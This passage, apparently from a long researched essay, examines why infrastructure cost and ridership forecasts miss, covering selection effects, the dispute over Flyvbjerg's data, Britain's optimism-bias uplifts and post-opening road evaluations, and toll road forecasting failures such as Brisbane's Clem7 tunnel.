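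Overruns may also have an even more innocent explanation. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that the estimated costs of Swedish road and rail projects rose by almost 60% on average between their first appearance in a national plan and the point when they were ready to start. But the most common change was close to zero, and half of the projects rose by 20% or less. A minority with enormous increases pulled up the average. Eliasson suggests that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost rather than its average cost. Suppose a tunnel has an 80% chance of costing 100 and a 20% chance of costing 250 because of bad rock. An engineer who estimates the most likely cost will say 100, but such tunnels cost 130 on average, so the average overrun will be 30% even if the engineer is neither optimistic nor dishonest.

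### The selection effect

Another explanation doesn't require the forecasts to be biased. Suppose many cities are considering a tram line, and every line would attract 100,000 riders a day. Forecasting methods are noisy, so each forecast is equally likely to be 70,000 or 130,000. The average forecast is 100,000, so the forecasts are unbiased.

The government builds only the lines with a forecast above 110. Every line that it builds therefore had a forecast of 130 and gets 100 riders:

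(100 − 130) / 130 = −23%

An auditor who checks the finished lines finds that every one fell 23% short of its forecast. The forecasts of 70 were too low, but nobody built those lines, so the auditor has no outcomes to compare them with. The same thing happens at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove this in general. Let *X* be the true payoff of a project and *Y* the forecast, with *Y* − *X* equal to zero on average over all candidates. If a project is more likely to go ahead when *Y* is higher, then the average of *Y* − *X* among the chosen projects must be above zero. This holds even when the forecast is only one influence on the decision.

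Raising the minimum forecast required for approval increases the apparent bias. If the tram forecasts were equally likely to be 70, 100 or 130, a minimum of 90 would let through the forecasts of 100 and 130, with an average shortfall of about 12%. A minimum of 110 would let through only the forecasts of 130, and the shortfall would be 23%. If a government responds to disappointing projects by demanding higher forecast benefits, the projects it approves will fall even further short of their forecasts. Selecting projects this way still helps when their true payoffs differ, because the chosen projects are better on average than a random pick.

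To see how large the effect of selection could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took the 461 road and rail projects shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the published costs and benefits as the true values, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then had the highest ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, costs were underestimated and benefits overestimated by about 15% each on average. With a standard deviation of 50%, both were off by about 30%. When only one project in ten was selected and the errors were 40%, costs were underestimated by almost 40% and benefits overestimated by almost 30%. Average cost overruns in 21 studies of real projects range from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could account for overruns of this size.

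Selection explains the errors in rail ridership forecasts less well. Eliasson and Fosgerau divide the benefit error by the outcome, so their 30% should be compared with the 105.6% by which rail forecasts were too high in the demand study, or 65.2% with Karlsruhe included. Selection could produce errors that large only if the forecasts were much noisier or the competition much fiercer than in these examples. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that projects can fall short on average even if nobody slants a forecast, so the shortfall does not prove deception. They also say that deception may still be common, and they think there is substantial evidence that it happens.

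Planners forecast traffic both with and without a new road, so if the road is never built, auditors can still check the forecast without it. In Nicolaisen's slides *Ex post evaluation and relevance to decision-making*, traffic in these cases mostly grew less than predicted. Selection should produce the opposite error, because a high forecast of traffic without the road makes the road look more urgent. The roads left unbuilt should therefore tend to be those with forecasts that were too low.

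A technical mistake could explain both this result and the tendency of new roads to carry more traffic than forecast. Næss and his co-authors report that road planners long believed new urban roads do not cause extra driving. A model built on that belief will predict too much traffic if the road is not built and too little if it is. This also makes road projects look better, because it exaggerates the congestion they would relieve. So even the fairly balanced road figures may contain a bias in favour of building.

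### The dispute over the data

The fiercest critics questioned the database. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the choice between "error" and "lie" a false dichotomy and questioned the methods of the 2002 cost study. In their reply, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors complained about the paper's language, which included a comparison with Machiavelli, and then answered the objections one by one.

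The most important objection concerns the baseline. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget set when the construction contract is signed, which would make the overruns smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that this baseline is right for judging contractors, but they wanted to know whether decision makers had good information. A budget set after the decision can't have informed it.

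That is a good answer, but it assumes we can tell when the decision was made. Eliasson compared 276 Swedish projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with the estimates at the government's final go-ahead. The average overrun was 4% and the median 1%. By the official definition, Swedish decision makers were well informed. But governments almost never cancel a project once it is in the national plan, so the real decision comes much earlier, before most of the increase of almost 60%. Eliasson calls this "lock-in". Once everybody knows a project will go ahead, its designers have less reason to save money, and municipalities and landowners can demand expensive additions in return for their cooperation.

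Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the sample was not representative and should have had 383 projects. Flyvbjerg's side is right that 383 has no special significance here. It is roughly how many people a pollster has to ask to measure a percentage to within five points. The main problem is that the sample was not random. The researchers took every project with usable data, and low p-values (small probabilities that chance alone would produce such a result) can't make up for that.

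The 2002 study had already acknowledged that its sample was probably unrepresentative. It argued that real overruns are, if anything, larger, because managers of bad projects hide their figures and managers who keep good records probably also run projects well. Its one piece of evidence was that road projects examined by Sweden's state auditor had larger overruns than the roads in its sample. The study says less about the opposite bias, toward projects that went badly. Researchers and auditors like to study failures, and one source for both the cost and the demand data is Peter Hall's book *Great Planning Disasters*. Nobody knows which bias is stronger.

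The data are not public, so outsiders can't check them. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors agree that the data should ideally be public, but say sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. The secrecy has hampered even Flyvbjerg's collaborators. When Næss wanted to find out where the 183 roads were, audit offices had anonymized so many that he could use only 84.

A second exchange in 2019 settled little. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, wrote that the evidence for a psychological explanation rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, answered that their critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors undefended and had quietly corrected the other, a recommendation to express the uncertainty of a cost estimate by its standard deviation. The standard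 deviation suits skewed data badly, so this criticism is fair, although the 2002 study also used it to summarise skewed data. Their criticism of Ika's evidence on 161 projects was stronger. That evidence came from supervisors' ratings on a seven-point scale, and Ika counted four of the seven points as success, so random ratings would have classed 57% of the projects as successful.

The database is good evidence that projects cost more than promised and that railways attract fewer riders, but not that most of the projects were a waste. Flyvbjerg and Bester write that errors of this size are likely to make governments start projects that "should never have been started". Whether that is true of a single project depends on how large its promised benefits were relative to its costs, and the published errors do not include that ratio. A railway with average errors costs 40% more and brings 34%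 less benefit than forecast. If planners had promised benefits of 3 for every 1 spent, it would still return about 1.4, but if they had promised 1.5, it would return 0.7 and lose money. The database also uses construction cost in place of all costs and first-year use in place of all benefits, and only 327 of the 2,062 projects have both figures.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Eliasson doubts that anyone can separate the causes and thinks it matters little, because the remedy is to keep reviewing projects and cancel those that turn out badly, whatever the cause. But some remedies depend on the cause. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have proposed professional and even criminal penalties for forecasters who consistently deceive. These might deter a liar, but they would do nothing about optimism, and punishing an honest forecaster for a selection effect would be unjust.

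The explanations do predict different things:

| Explanation | What an auditor should find if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | Private forecasts are less rosy than published ones, and the bias grows with the money at stake |
| Optimism bias | Private forecasts are as rosy as published ones, and the bias remains when the forecaster has nothing to gain |
| Selection effect | There is no bias across all candidates, built and unbuilt, and the apparent bias grows as a smaller share gets built |
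| Assumption drag | Forecasts from the same period miss in the same direction, and the error mostly disappears when the true inputs replace the assumed ones |

Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a test that needs only finished projects. If forecast errors simply add to the true payoff, selection should make the overestimate largest for the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project gets chosen only when its forecast is far too high. However, a dishonest promoter also has the most reason to exaggerate when the project is poor, so finding this pattern would not rule out deliberate exaggeration.

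Eliasson cites Norwegian research in which outside checks of early cost estimates greatly reduced overruns, but this does not show what caused the overruns either. Checks can catch lies and correct optimism, but they also make estimates less noisy, which shrinks the selection effect.

The most useful missing records are the forecasts for projects that nobody built. These projects have no final cost, but estimates made at the final go-ahead could stand in for it, since they are nearly unbiased in the Swedish data. A government could take some rejected projects through the same detailed planning and compare the resulting estimates with the first ones. If the first estimates turn out too low only for the chosen projects, selection is probably the main cause, but if they are too low for the rejected projects as well, it is not. Eliasson already recommends planning more projects in detail than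 the country can afford to build and dropping the worst, which would also produce these records.

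## Britain: correcting forecasts by past error and checking roads after they open

A government can correct forecasts without knowing why they fail. If rail projects have typically cost 40% more than estimated, it can add 40% to the next estimate, whether the estimators were dishonest, optimistic or unlucky. The British government has asked for corrections of this kind since 2003. Separately, the body that runs England's motorways and main A roads has since 2002 checked its major schemes against their forecasts after they opened.

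### From 50 projects to a rule for new estimates

The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002) reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) summarises its method. Each type of project had an upper and a lower bound for optimism bias. Planners started at the upper bound and moved down as they produced evidence that they were managing the risks. The bounds for construction cost were 66% and 6% for unusual civil engineering works, based on 13 projects, and 44% and 3% for standard civil engineering, based on three road schemes.

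The Treasury made this policy in 2003. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, a supplement to its manual for judging spending proposals, told officials to make "explicit, empirically based adjustments" to estimates of cost, benefits and duration. The Treasury wanted the adjustments to be based on data from past projects and encouraged departments to collect it.

The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to develop corrections for transport cost estimates. Their guidance, *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004), set cost uplifts, the percentages that planners add to an estimate to offset the errors found in past projects. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted national money for transport projects had to use these uplifts.

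### How reference class forecasting works

Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky described the idea behind the method in 1979. Like Kahneman's curriculum team, planners usually take an "inside view" and look only at their own project. An "outside view" uses the record of similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains the steps of the method with the British figures.

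Suppose engineers estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million. The analyst first chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough that its projects resemble the new one. The 2004 class for roads had 172 projects, 128 of them British.

The analyst then calculates the cost overrun of each project in constant prices and sorts the results from lowest to highest. Of the 172 roads, 40% had overruns of 10% or less, and 80% had overruns of 32% or less.

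Next, whoever pays for the project decides how large a chance of overrun to accept. A ministry with hundreds of projects might accept 50%, because savings on some will offset overruns on others. A city building one line with no other money should choose 20% or 10%.

The distribution gives an uplift of 15% for a 50% chance of overrun, which makes the budget £115 million. The uplift is 32% for a 20% chance and 45% for a 10% chance. The corresponding uplifts for rail are 40%, 57% and 68%. It is easy to pick the wrong one. Flyvbjerg's own example applies the 57% uplift to a £300 million metro and arrives at £504 million, which is the result for the 68% uplift. The correct figure is £471 million.

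The class contains only built projects, so their forecast errors already include any selection effect. The uplift therefore suits a project that is about to go ahead, even if the original estimates for all candidates were unbiased.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the uplifts came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed plans for Line 2 of a tram network in Edinburgh for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had a base estimate of £255 million and had added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism bias. Arup applied the rail uplifts instead:

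£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million (50% chance of overrun)

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million (20% chance of overrun)

The promoter's total of about £320 million was below even the figure that the project had a 50% chance of exceeding. Arup thought £400 million was probably too low as well, because the uplifts were based on estimates made at the final decision to build, and Line 2 had not yet reached that stage.

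In 2005 the promoter instead classed the tram as standard civil engineering, which meant comparing it with Mott MacDonald's three road schemes. That gave a starting uplift of 44%, which the promoter cut to 24%, saying it was making progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 it dropped the uplift.

Instead, the promoter relied on a risk register. Staff listed what could go wrong, gave each event a probability and a cost, and ran a computer simulation that repeatedly combined the events at random. They concluded that a 15% contingency had a 90% chance of being enough. The government's rail data implied 68%. The final business case in December 2007 put the first phase at £498 million, including £49 million for contingencies.

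The promoter argued that its 90% figure was more cautious than the official rule for projects at this stage. That rule was to take the average result of the risk simulation and add 6% to the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this for the first two phases together, using the promoter's numbers. The promoter had allowed £51.6 million for risk. The official rule required £72.6 million, made up of the average result of £38.6 million and £34.0 million for the 6%.

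The rule itself was also weak. An allowance of £72.6 million is about 14% of the base cost, while past rail projects typically overran by 40%. Flyvbjerg and COWI had measured that 40% at the final decision to build, but the Department for Transport applied it to an earlier stage of planning. It then reduced the uplift to 6% by the final decision, using a figure from Mott MacDonald. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the data did not support an uplift that small.

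Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, told the promoter that a 12% risk allowance looked optimistic for a rail project. The promoter and the council replied that their contracts gave the project a different risk profile. But Mott MacDonald had attributed only 2% of the optimism bias in such projects to procurement, and 35% to inadequate business cases.

The tram cost 52% more than estimated in constant prices, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. That implies a final cost of about £680 million if they counted from the base estimate of £449 million, or about £760 million if they counted from the full £498 million. A 57% uplift on the base estimate would have produced a budget of £705 million. Flyvbjerg helped design the uplifts, so he is not a neutral judge of them, and one project can't prove a method right. Still, the promoter had the relevant rail figures three years before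 the final business case and did not use them.

### Which projects belong in the class?

A tram can belong with railways, with public works in general or only with other trams, and the choice changes the answer. The usual reply is to let statistics decide. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) shows how far that gets. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects, whose database grew out of Flyvbjerg's, enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355 and the road class from 172 to 977. These are the resulting uplifts at the final decision to build:

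| Type of project | 2004, 50% chance of overrun | 2020, 50% chance | 2004, 20% chance | 2020, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Rail | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

The estimate of the typical rail overrun halved, probably because the first sample was small and unrepresentative. The uplift for cautious buyers hardly changed, so overruns on bad rail projects are about as large as the 2004 data suggested.

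The consultants tested whether various groups needed separate classes. Bridges and tunnels did not differ significantly, so they stayed in one class. Cost overruns on British roads differed significantly from those on roads elsewhere in three of four tests. The consultants recommended a British class, which lowers the uplift for a 20% chance of overrun from 47% to 37%, or by £50 million on a £500 million road.

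For rail, they found no difference between British and international projects and recommended the international class. But they had only 18 British rail projects, and they consider a class of fewer than 20 too small to use. Statistical tests can therefore help identify some bad choices of class, such as grouping a tram with bypasses, but somebody still has to decide which groups to test. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is hardest for new and unfamiliar technologies, because they have few precedents.

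The revision also contradicts the idea that uplifts can shrink steadily as planning proceeds. For a typical rail project, the uplift is 19% at all three approval stages. Only the cautious figure falls, from 121% at the first stage to 77% and then 60%. But the early figures look less reliable than the final ones. For rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings and rolling stock, the cautious uplift is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the first stage than at the final one, and 17 points higher at the second. Five types of project are unlikely to have identical gaps by chance, so the consultants seem to have estimated the extra risk once and added it to each type.

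### Do uplifts become money to spend?

Builders say that reserves get spent because they are there. If a contractor knows that a £100 million road has a budget of £132 million, it has less reason to finish for £110 million. Flyvbjerg accepts this objection and says that uplifts must be combined with tight contracts and incentives to control costs. The owner can also keep the reserve out of the project manager's control. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend deciding separately how much contingency the builders, the project director and the owner should each hold.

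Spending the reserve would also distort the data. The 2020 revision measures overruns from the base cost, which excludes any allowance for risk. If managers spend their uplifts, their projects will add larger overruns to the next reference class, which will seem to justify the same uplifts or even higher ones.

Promoters can get around the method too, for instance by lowering the base estimate because they know somebody will add to it. Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, notes that Britain and Denmark have made funding depend on taking the outside view, but agrees that any method can be gamed unless accurate forecasting is also rewarded.

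TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports a different objection. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries told the National Infrastructure Commission that "these massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects. Omitting the allowances also distorts comparisons if rail estimates are usually less accurate than road estimates. But the objection is fair for projects within a class, because a single uplift treats careful and careless estimators alike. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift for planners who can show that they estimate better than their colleagues did, and Edinburgh's promoter thought it had shown something similar.

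### Going back to English roads

Uplifts correct a forecast before construction, and Post-Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) checks it after the road opens. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's main roads, and its predecessors have carried out POPE studies of major schemes since 2002.

Before construction, staff collect data on existing conditions. After the road opens, evaluators measure traffic, journey times, collisions and effects on the environment, and compare them with the forecasts. They then re-estimate the value of the road's benefits over its appraisal period of 30 to 60 years. For most of the programme's life they did this one and five years after opening. National Highways' *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) replaces the two studies with a single study at three years, because one year of data was often too little and customers had to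 wait too long for the second study.

The company occasionally combines the studies. Its *Evaluation Insight Paper* (2019), published under the company's former name, Highways England, covers 85 schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014.

| Measure | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a scheme | £124 million | £124 million |
| Value of journey time savings, 81 schemes | £32.7 billion | £23.0 billion |
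| Collisions prevented per year on the improved roads, 26 schemes | 107.5 | 99.6 |
| Collisions prevented per year across the wider area, 31 schemes | 442.6 | 132.2 |

The cost forecasts were right on average, but only about half of the schemes cost within 15% of their forecast. Of the forecasts for traffic after opening, 59% were within 15% of the actual figure, the department's standard for accuracy, and more were too high than too low. The most common reason for a high forecast was that traffic did not grow as assumed, often because the forecast predated the 2008 recession. This is the reverse of the Danish problem, with many forecasts sharing one wrong assumption.

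The lower traffic probably explains most of the 30% shortfall in journey time benefits. On the 21 to 29 schemes with detailed forecasts, drivers saved about three minutes per rush-hour journey, as planners had predicted, but there were fewer drivers than expected. The schemes still returned about £3 for every £1 spent, because the forecast benefits had been well above the costs.

More recent results are much worse. In February 2026 the government published 16 evaluations of smart motorways, which use variable speed limits and in many cases turn the hard shoulder into a traffic lane. The Office of Rail and Road's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* (2026) summarises them. Eight of the 11 schemes with a five-year study were not on track to deliver the value for money that planners had expected. Safety results were better, with ten of the 12 schemes studied after three or five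 years delivering the expected improvements. The regulator also reviewed eight recent five-year studies of other road schemes and concluded that, in general, schemes fall short of their expected value.

Transport Action Network's *Smart motorway POPE findings* (2026), a table by a campaign group, lists the journey time benefits of the 11 schemes. Planners had forecast £9.8 billion in 2010 prices, and the evaluators' new estimates add up to just under £2.0 billion, 80% less. One widening of the M25 accounts for slightly more than all of that, since the other ten schemes together total minus £88 million. Seven of the 11 have negative benefits, meaning that journeys are slower than they would have been without the scheme.

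Such a result depends on estimating how fast traffic would have moved without the scheme. Until 2023 the evaluators compared journey times before and after, so growing traffic could make a useful road look harmful. They now estimate speeds without the scheme from traffic growth and standard curves that relate traffic to speed. This comparison is fairer, but half of it now comes from a model.

The results also took a long time to come out. According to the campaign group's table, the company had signed off nine of the 16 studies in September 2023, more than two years before publication. The trade magazine Highways obtained another study, on a stretch of the M1, through a freedom of information request. Planners had expected that scheme to return £1.40 for every £1 spent, and the evaluation put the figure at minus 80 pence.

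### Have British estimates improved?

The best test would compare final costs with budgets for projects approved before and after 2003, but the 2020 revision groups all British projects together. Across that group, 202 roads cost an average of 20% more than their base estimates, and 18 rail projects cost 39% more. These figures can't show that the uplifts failed, because base estimates don't include the uplift. The uplifts worked if the base estimate plus the uplift was close to the final cost.

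For rail, there is evidence that it was. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that costs rose by only 7% on average across the planning stages, once uplifts and contingencies are counted. This may not hold for large new lines. The consultants examined 5,294 finished projects in the records of Network Rail, which runs the national railway. Most were maintenance or small improvements, and the median cost across all the projects was £650,000.

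For roads, the matching averages of £124 million are encouraging, and Highways England says that cost forecasts improved over time. But some of those schemes opened before the uplifts existed, and planners must have estimated the costs of many others before 2004. Ten years after the Treasury's guidance, the National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) said that the government still had to tackle over-optimism. And in the year to March 2026, the forecast cost of National Highways' current programme rose by £886 million, or 7.8%.

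The clearest tests of the method come from outside British transport. The 2020 revision describes research on 420 building projects in Turkey, in which uplifts based on three quarters of the projects made the estimates for the rest more accurate. In a study of 56 construction projects, the method outperformed both risk simulation and a standard technique for tracking costs, and it worked best when all the projects in the class came from a single company. It did poorly on 65 small chemical projects, which were too varied to form a useful class. The method can therefore improve estimates when the projects are large and similar enough, but nobody yet knows how much it has improved British estimates.

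Forecasts of benefits went largely uncorrected for longer than forecasts of costs. The Treasury had asked for adjustments to benefits in 2003, but the transport uplifts of 2004 covered only construction costs. The 2020 revision added figures for benefits. By these figures, British roads fell short of their forecasts by an average of only 1% across 219 schemes. But the consultants measured a road's benefits by counting its traffic, and a smart motorway can carry all the traffic forecast without saving drivers any time.

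## Toll roads: lenders, investors and courts

A toll road, unlike an untolled one, earns less than expected when traffic falls short of the forecast, and its owner may then be unable to repay its loans. Lenders therefore had a reason to check forecasts, and from 2002 to 2005 the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's published yearly comparisons of forecast and actual traffic on toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world.

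### What the rating agency found

The 2005 study covered 104 projects. Traffic in the first year after opening averaged 23% below forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, according to a 2011 review by BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau. Robert Bain, who had worked on the rating agency's studies, published the same average in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (2009). If the errors follow a bell curve, about one road in five reached its forecast.

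Standard & Poor's thought the true record was probably worse, because its sample contained too many projects with good credit. Forecasts of truck traffic also varied more than forecasts of car traffic, which matters to lenders because trucks pay higher tolls.

*Traffic forecasting risk study update 2004* compared toll roads with the roads in Flyvbjerg's database, more than 90% of them untolled. Traffic averaged 76% of forecast on the toll roads and 96% on the others, a gap of 20 percentage points. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reported that traffic on their 183 roads averaged 9.5% above forecast, which would make the gap more than 30 points. The spread of forecast errors was similar in both groups. Bain, in *Travel Demand Forecasts*, found a similar pattern for 55 untolled English roads from the POPE programme, where the forecasts had almost no bias but the errors had a standard deviation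 of 22 points. Toll road forecasts are therefore far more biased than other road forecasts, but not much noisier.

Charging a toll doesn't have to cause this bias. On Norwegian toll roads, traffic averaged only 3% below forecast, as NCHRP reports.

### Whether traffic catches up later

Standard & Poor's found that toll-road forecasts hardly became more accurate after the first year, with average traffic staying between 77% and 80% of forecast over the first five years. It checked this after critics told Bain that first-year figures were a poor test of forecasts because accuracy always improves later.

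However, the set of roads in that average changes over time. The data behind one of Bain's charts cover 40 toll roads in their first year, when traffic averaged 26% below forecast, but only 20 in their fifth, when it averaged 24% below. Those 20 roads had started 33% below forecast, so they gained just over two points a year. The other 20 had started only 20% below, and losing them from the average hid most of the improvement. The bias does persist, but it shrinks slowly, at a rate close to the 2.44 points a year found on Australian toll roads.

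Slow improvement may come too late for lenders, since toll roads are most likely to default in their first years. Melbourne's CityLink took seven years to reach its forecast, and Bain doubts that it would survive that long today.

On the five Australian toll roads with first-year data, traffic averaged 45% below forecast, a larger shortfall than the world average. But BITRE warns that five roads are too few to show that Australian forecasts were worse.

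### Why bidding inflates forecasts

Some of the bias may be an honest mistake about drivers. In *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?*, Goodwin (2014) recalls warning with the economist David Hensher ten years earlier that standard methods would overestimate toll revenue. Forecasters often used one average value for drivers' time, but a few people value their time very highly and pull up the average. Suppose the average driver would pay $5 to save 15 minutes, but most drivers would pay only $3. A model based on the average will predict that nearly everybody will pay a $4 toll, when most drivers will stay on the free road.

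The way governments award toll roads adds to the problem. Companies bid for concessions, which give them the right to build a road and collect its tolls for decades. In Australia, the government had usually fixed the design and tolls before bidding began, so companies competed mainly on their traffic and revenue forecasts, according to Oxera's *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2012), a study for the Australian government. A higher forecast let a bidder offer the government a larger upfront payment.

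This inflates the winning forecast even if every bidder is honest. Economists call this form of the selection effect the winner's curse. Suppose four bidders make unbiased forecasts with a standard deviation of 25%. The highest forecast will be about 26% too high on average, so traffic will fall roughly 20% short of it. With two bidders, the shortfall would be about 12%, so more competition makes the winning forecast worse.

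Honest errors probably don't explain the Australian bids. Bain reports that the losing bidders' revenue forecasts clustered around half the winner's, and unbiased errors of 25% would seldom produce a gap that wide.

A company can profit from inflating the traffic forecast for a toll road that it then buys. PPIAF (2016), a fund in the World Bank Group that advises developing countries, explains that bidders can earn more from building a road than they lose on their shares when traffic disappoints. Lenders bear much of the loss, and governments may end up bailing out the project. In Australia, construction companies and investment banks led the bidding groups and sold shares on to outside investors. Traffic consultants often worked for large success fees. Bain has listed 21 ways to inflate a toll road forecast, such as using surveys designed to give the desired answer, counting on housing that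 nobody has committed to build, and ignoring the road's physical capacity.

Investors can protect themselves by scoring a forecaster's past forecasts before they invest. Flyvbjerg did this for a company considering investing in a railway that he calls the "A-Train". The forecast was 14.1 million passengers in the first year, but demand for 61 comparable rail projects had averaged 59% of forecast, which implied 8.3 million. The forecaster could not or would not document its past accuracy. Flyvbjerg found results for two of its earlier projects, for which it had forecast almost three times and six times the actual demand. The company did not invest. In Flyvbjerg's data, five privately funded railways attracted 30% of forecast demand on average, against 62% for 56 publicly funded ones, although the forecaster had argued that private funding makes forecasts more accurate.

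### Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel

The Clem7 is a 4.8-kilometre road tunnel under Brisbane that cost about A$3 billion. Its owner, RiverCity Motorway, raised part of the money by selling shares to the public in 2006, using traffic forecasts by the engineering firm AECOM. The tunnel opened in 2010. Harvey, in *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads*, a presentation for BITRE, compares the forecasts with the traffic counts:

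| Month after opening | Forecast vehicles per day | Counted vehicles per day | Percent difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 21,000 | −65 |
| 3 | 80,000 | 23,000 | −71 |
| 6 | 91,000 | 28,000 | −69 |
| 9 | 94,000 | 24,000 | −74 |
| 12 | 95,000 | 26,000 | −73 |

These figures understate the forecast's error, because RiverCity charged lower tolls than AECOM had assumed. If toll road errors follow the distribution in the 2005 study, only about 3% of forecasts are this far off.

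RiverCity cut the value of its assets by A$1.56 billion in 2010 and collapsed in February 2011 owing A$1.3 billion, according to press coverage quoted in Viewpoint Vancouver's *How could they get it so wrong?* (2011). A new owner bought the tunnel in 2013 for A$618 million. Traffic stayed below the forecast, and the blog Road Pricing put it at 27,000 vehicles a day in 2016.

### The investors' lawsuit

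In May 2012, investors sued AECOM and two RiverCity companies. They alleged that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecasts and had left out information that investors needed (*Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2016). AECOM's full report contained a "base" case meant for shareholders and a more conservative "bank" case meant for lenders. The public offer document included only the base case.

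This was risky for AECOM because, under Australian law, a consultant that agrees to have its work included in such a document can be liable if the work is misleading or omits something that would deter a reasonable investor.

Goodwin also reports a claim that AECOM had earlier given Brisbane's council a forecast half as high as the published one. If true, this would point to deliberate slanting rather than optimism. The forecast for the banks is weaker evidence of slanting. Lenders want to know what happens if things go badly, so AECOM could have prepared a cautious forecast for them and still believed its higher one.

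AECOM made the case much more complicated by bringing claims against ten other parties, including builders, a bank and a law firm. After six mediations, the two sides agreed by the end of May 2016 to settle for A$121 million. A three-month trial had been due to start that September, so no court ruled on the dispute. The investors' law firm, Maurice Blackburn, says the settlement involved no admissions. The 696 investors' legal costs came to A$19.2 million, and the company that funded the lawsuit expected revenue of about A$40 million, according to FIIG's *IMF announces major win on Rivercity class action* (2016). At least a third of the settlement therefore did not go to the investors.

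AECOM separately paid A$280 million to settle with RiverCity's creditors, as InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road* reports.

Clem7 was one of several cases. In 2014 Goodwin counted five Australian lawsuits against the forecasters AECOM, Arup, Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen. The earliest lawsuit for which Bain gives a date began in September 2009 and sought A$144 million over Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel.

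### What Australian authorities changed

In 2006, the auditor-general of New South Wales recommended that forecasters give a range of likely traffic and that officials test whether a project would survive the low end. After Clem7 failed, the federal government held a symposium in June 2011, commissioned an investigation of several toll road forecasts and consulted the industry on remedies.

By 2012 Australian governments had begun to move away from upfront payments. Oxera welcomed the change because such payments reward high forecasts. Investors had also become more cautious. BITRE wrote in 2011 that no privately financed project in which investors carried the traffic risk had gone ahead in Australia since the global financial crisis.

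Oxera also proposed requiring a deposit that grows with the size of the bid. Another proposal, already in use in some countries, was a concession that ends once tolls have brought in an agreed sum, adjusted for the timing of the payments. The company that asks for the smallest sum wins, so inflating the traffic forecast doesn't help it. If traffic is lower than expected, the company collects tolls for longer, although it could still run out of cash in the early years.

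Oxera also described how the water regulator for England and Wales handles companies' spending forecasts. A company earns more by forecasting accurately than by exaggerating or understating its needs, which is the same idea as Brier's squared penalty. Oxera thought toll road companies could be paid for accuracy in a similar way.

PPIAF proposes that governments penalise or disqualify bidders whose forecasts far exceed the government's own. This works only if the government's forecast is honest, and PPIAF also warns that politicians have reasons to inflate it.

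### Should forecasters pay for their errors?

Flyvbjerg would retrain forecasters who make honest mistakes, but fire those who deceive and prosecute them in serious cases. He also wants professional societies to expel members who produce unethical forecasts. Clients, in his view, should reward forecasters for accuracy and make them financially liable for inaccuracy. He argues that forecasters currently sell a product without having to show that it has ever worked.

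AECOM said it was "neither legally nor ethically responsible" for the Clem7 investors' losses. Denis Johnson, a former AECOM director whom Goodwin quotes, argued that everybody in a toll road deal has a different appetite for risk and wants a forecast to match. He said that if a developer asks for a forecast based on optimistic assumptions, the adviser isn't to blame when it turns out too high. He thought the trouble started when developers invited the public to invest on the basis of those forecasts.

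Goodwin didn't accept this. He asked how assuming a future that people don't believe in could suit their appetite for risk. But he sympathised with consultants who follow their clients' orders, and suggested a code of ethics that would bind clients too. Johnson's defence is reasonable for a private report that states its assumptions, but much weaker once the consultant agrees to publish only the optimistic case.

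Liability for inaccuracy alone would be unfair. An unbiased forecaster whose errors were spread as widely as those in the 2005 study would still see traffic fall more than 25% short of the forecast about one time in six. Investors also sue only when traffic is lower than forecast, so a forecaster who fears lawsuits has a reason to forecast low rather than accurately. Liability for misleading or incomplete disclosure avoids most of this problem, because a consultant can comply by publishing the cautious case alongside the main forecast.

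The lawsuits made it riskier to forecast traffic for investors. AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads, a cautious step that doesn't improve anyone's forecasts. Other firms may prefer to add disclaimers, which can protect a consultant without correcting an inflated forecast. Bain says consultants on the failed Australian roads already used disclaimers extensively.

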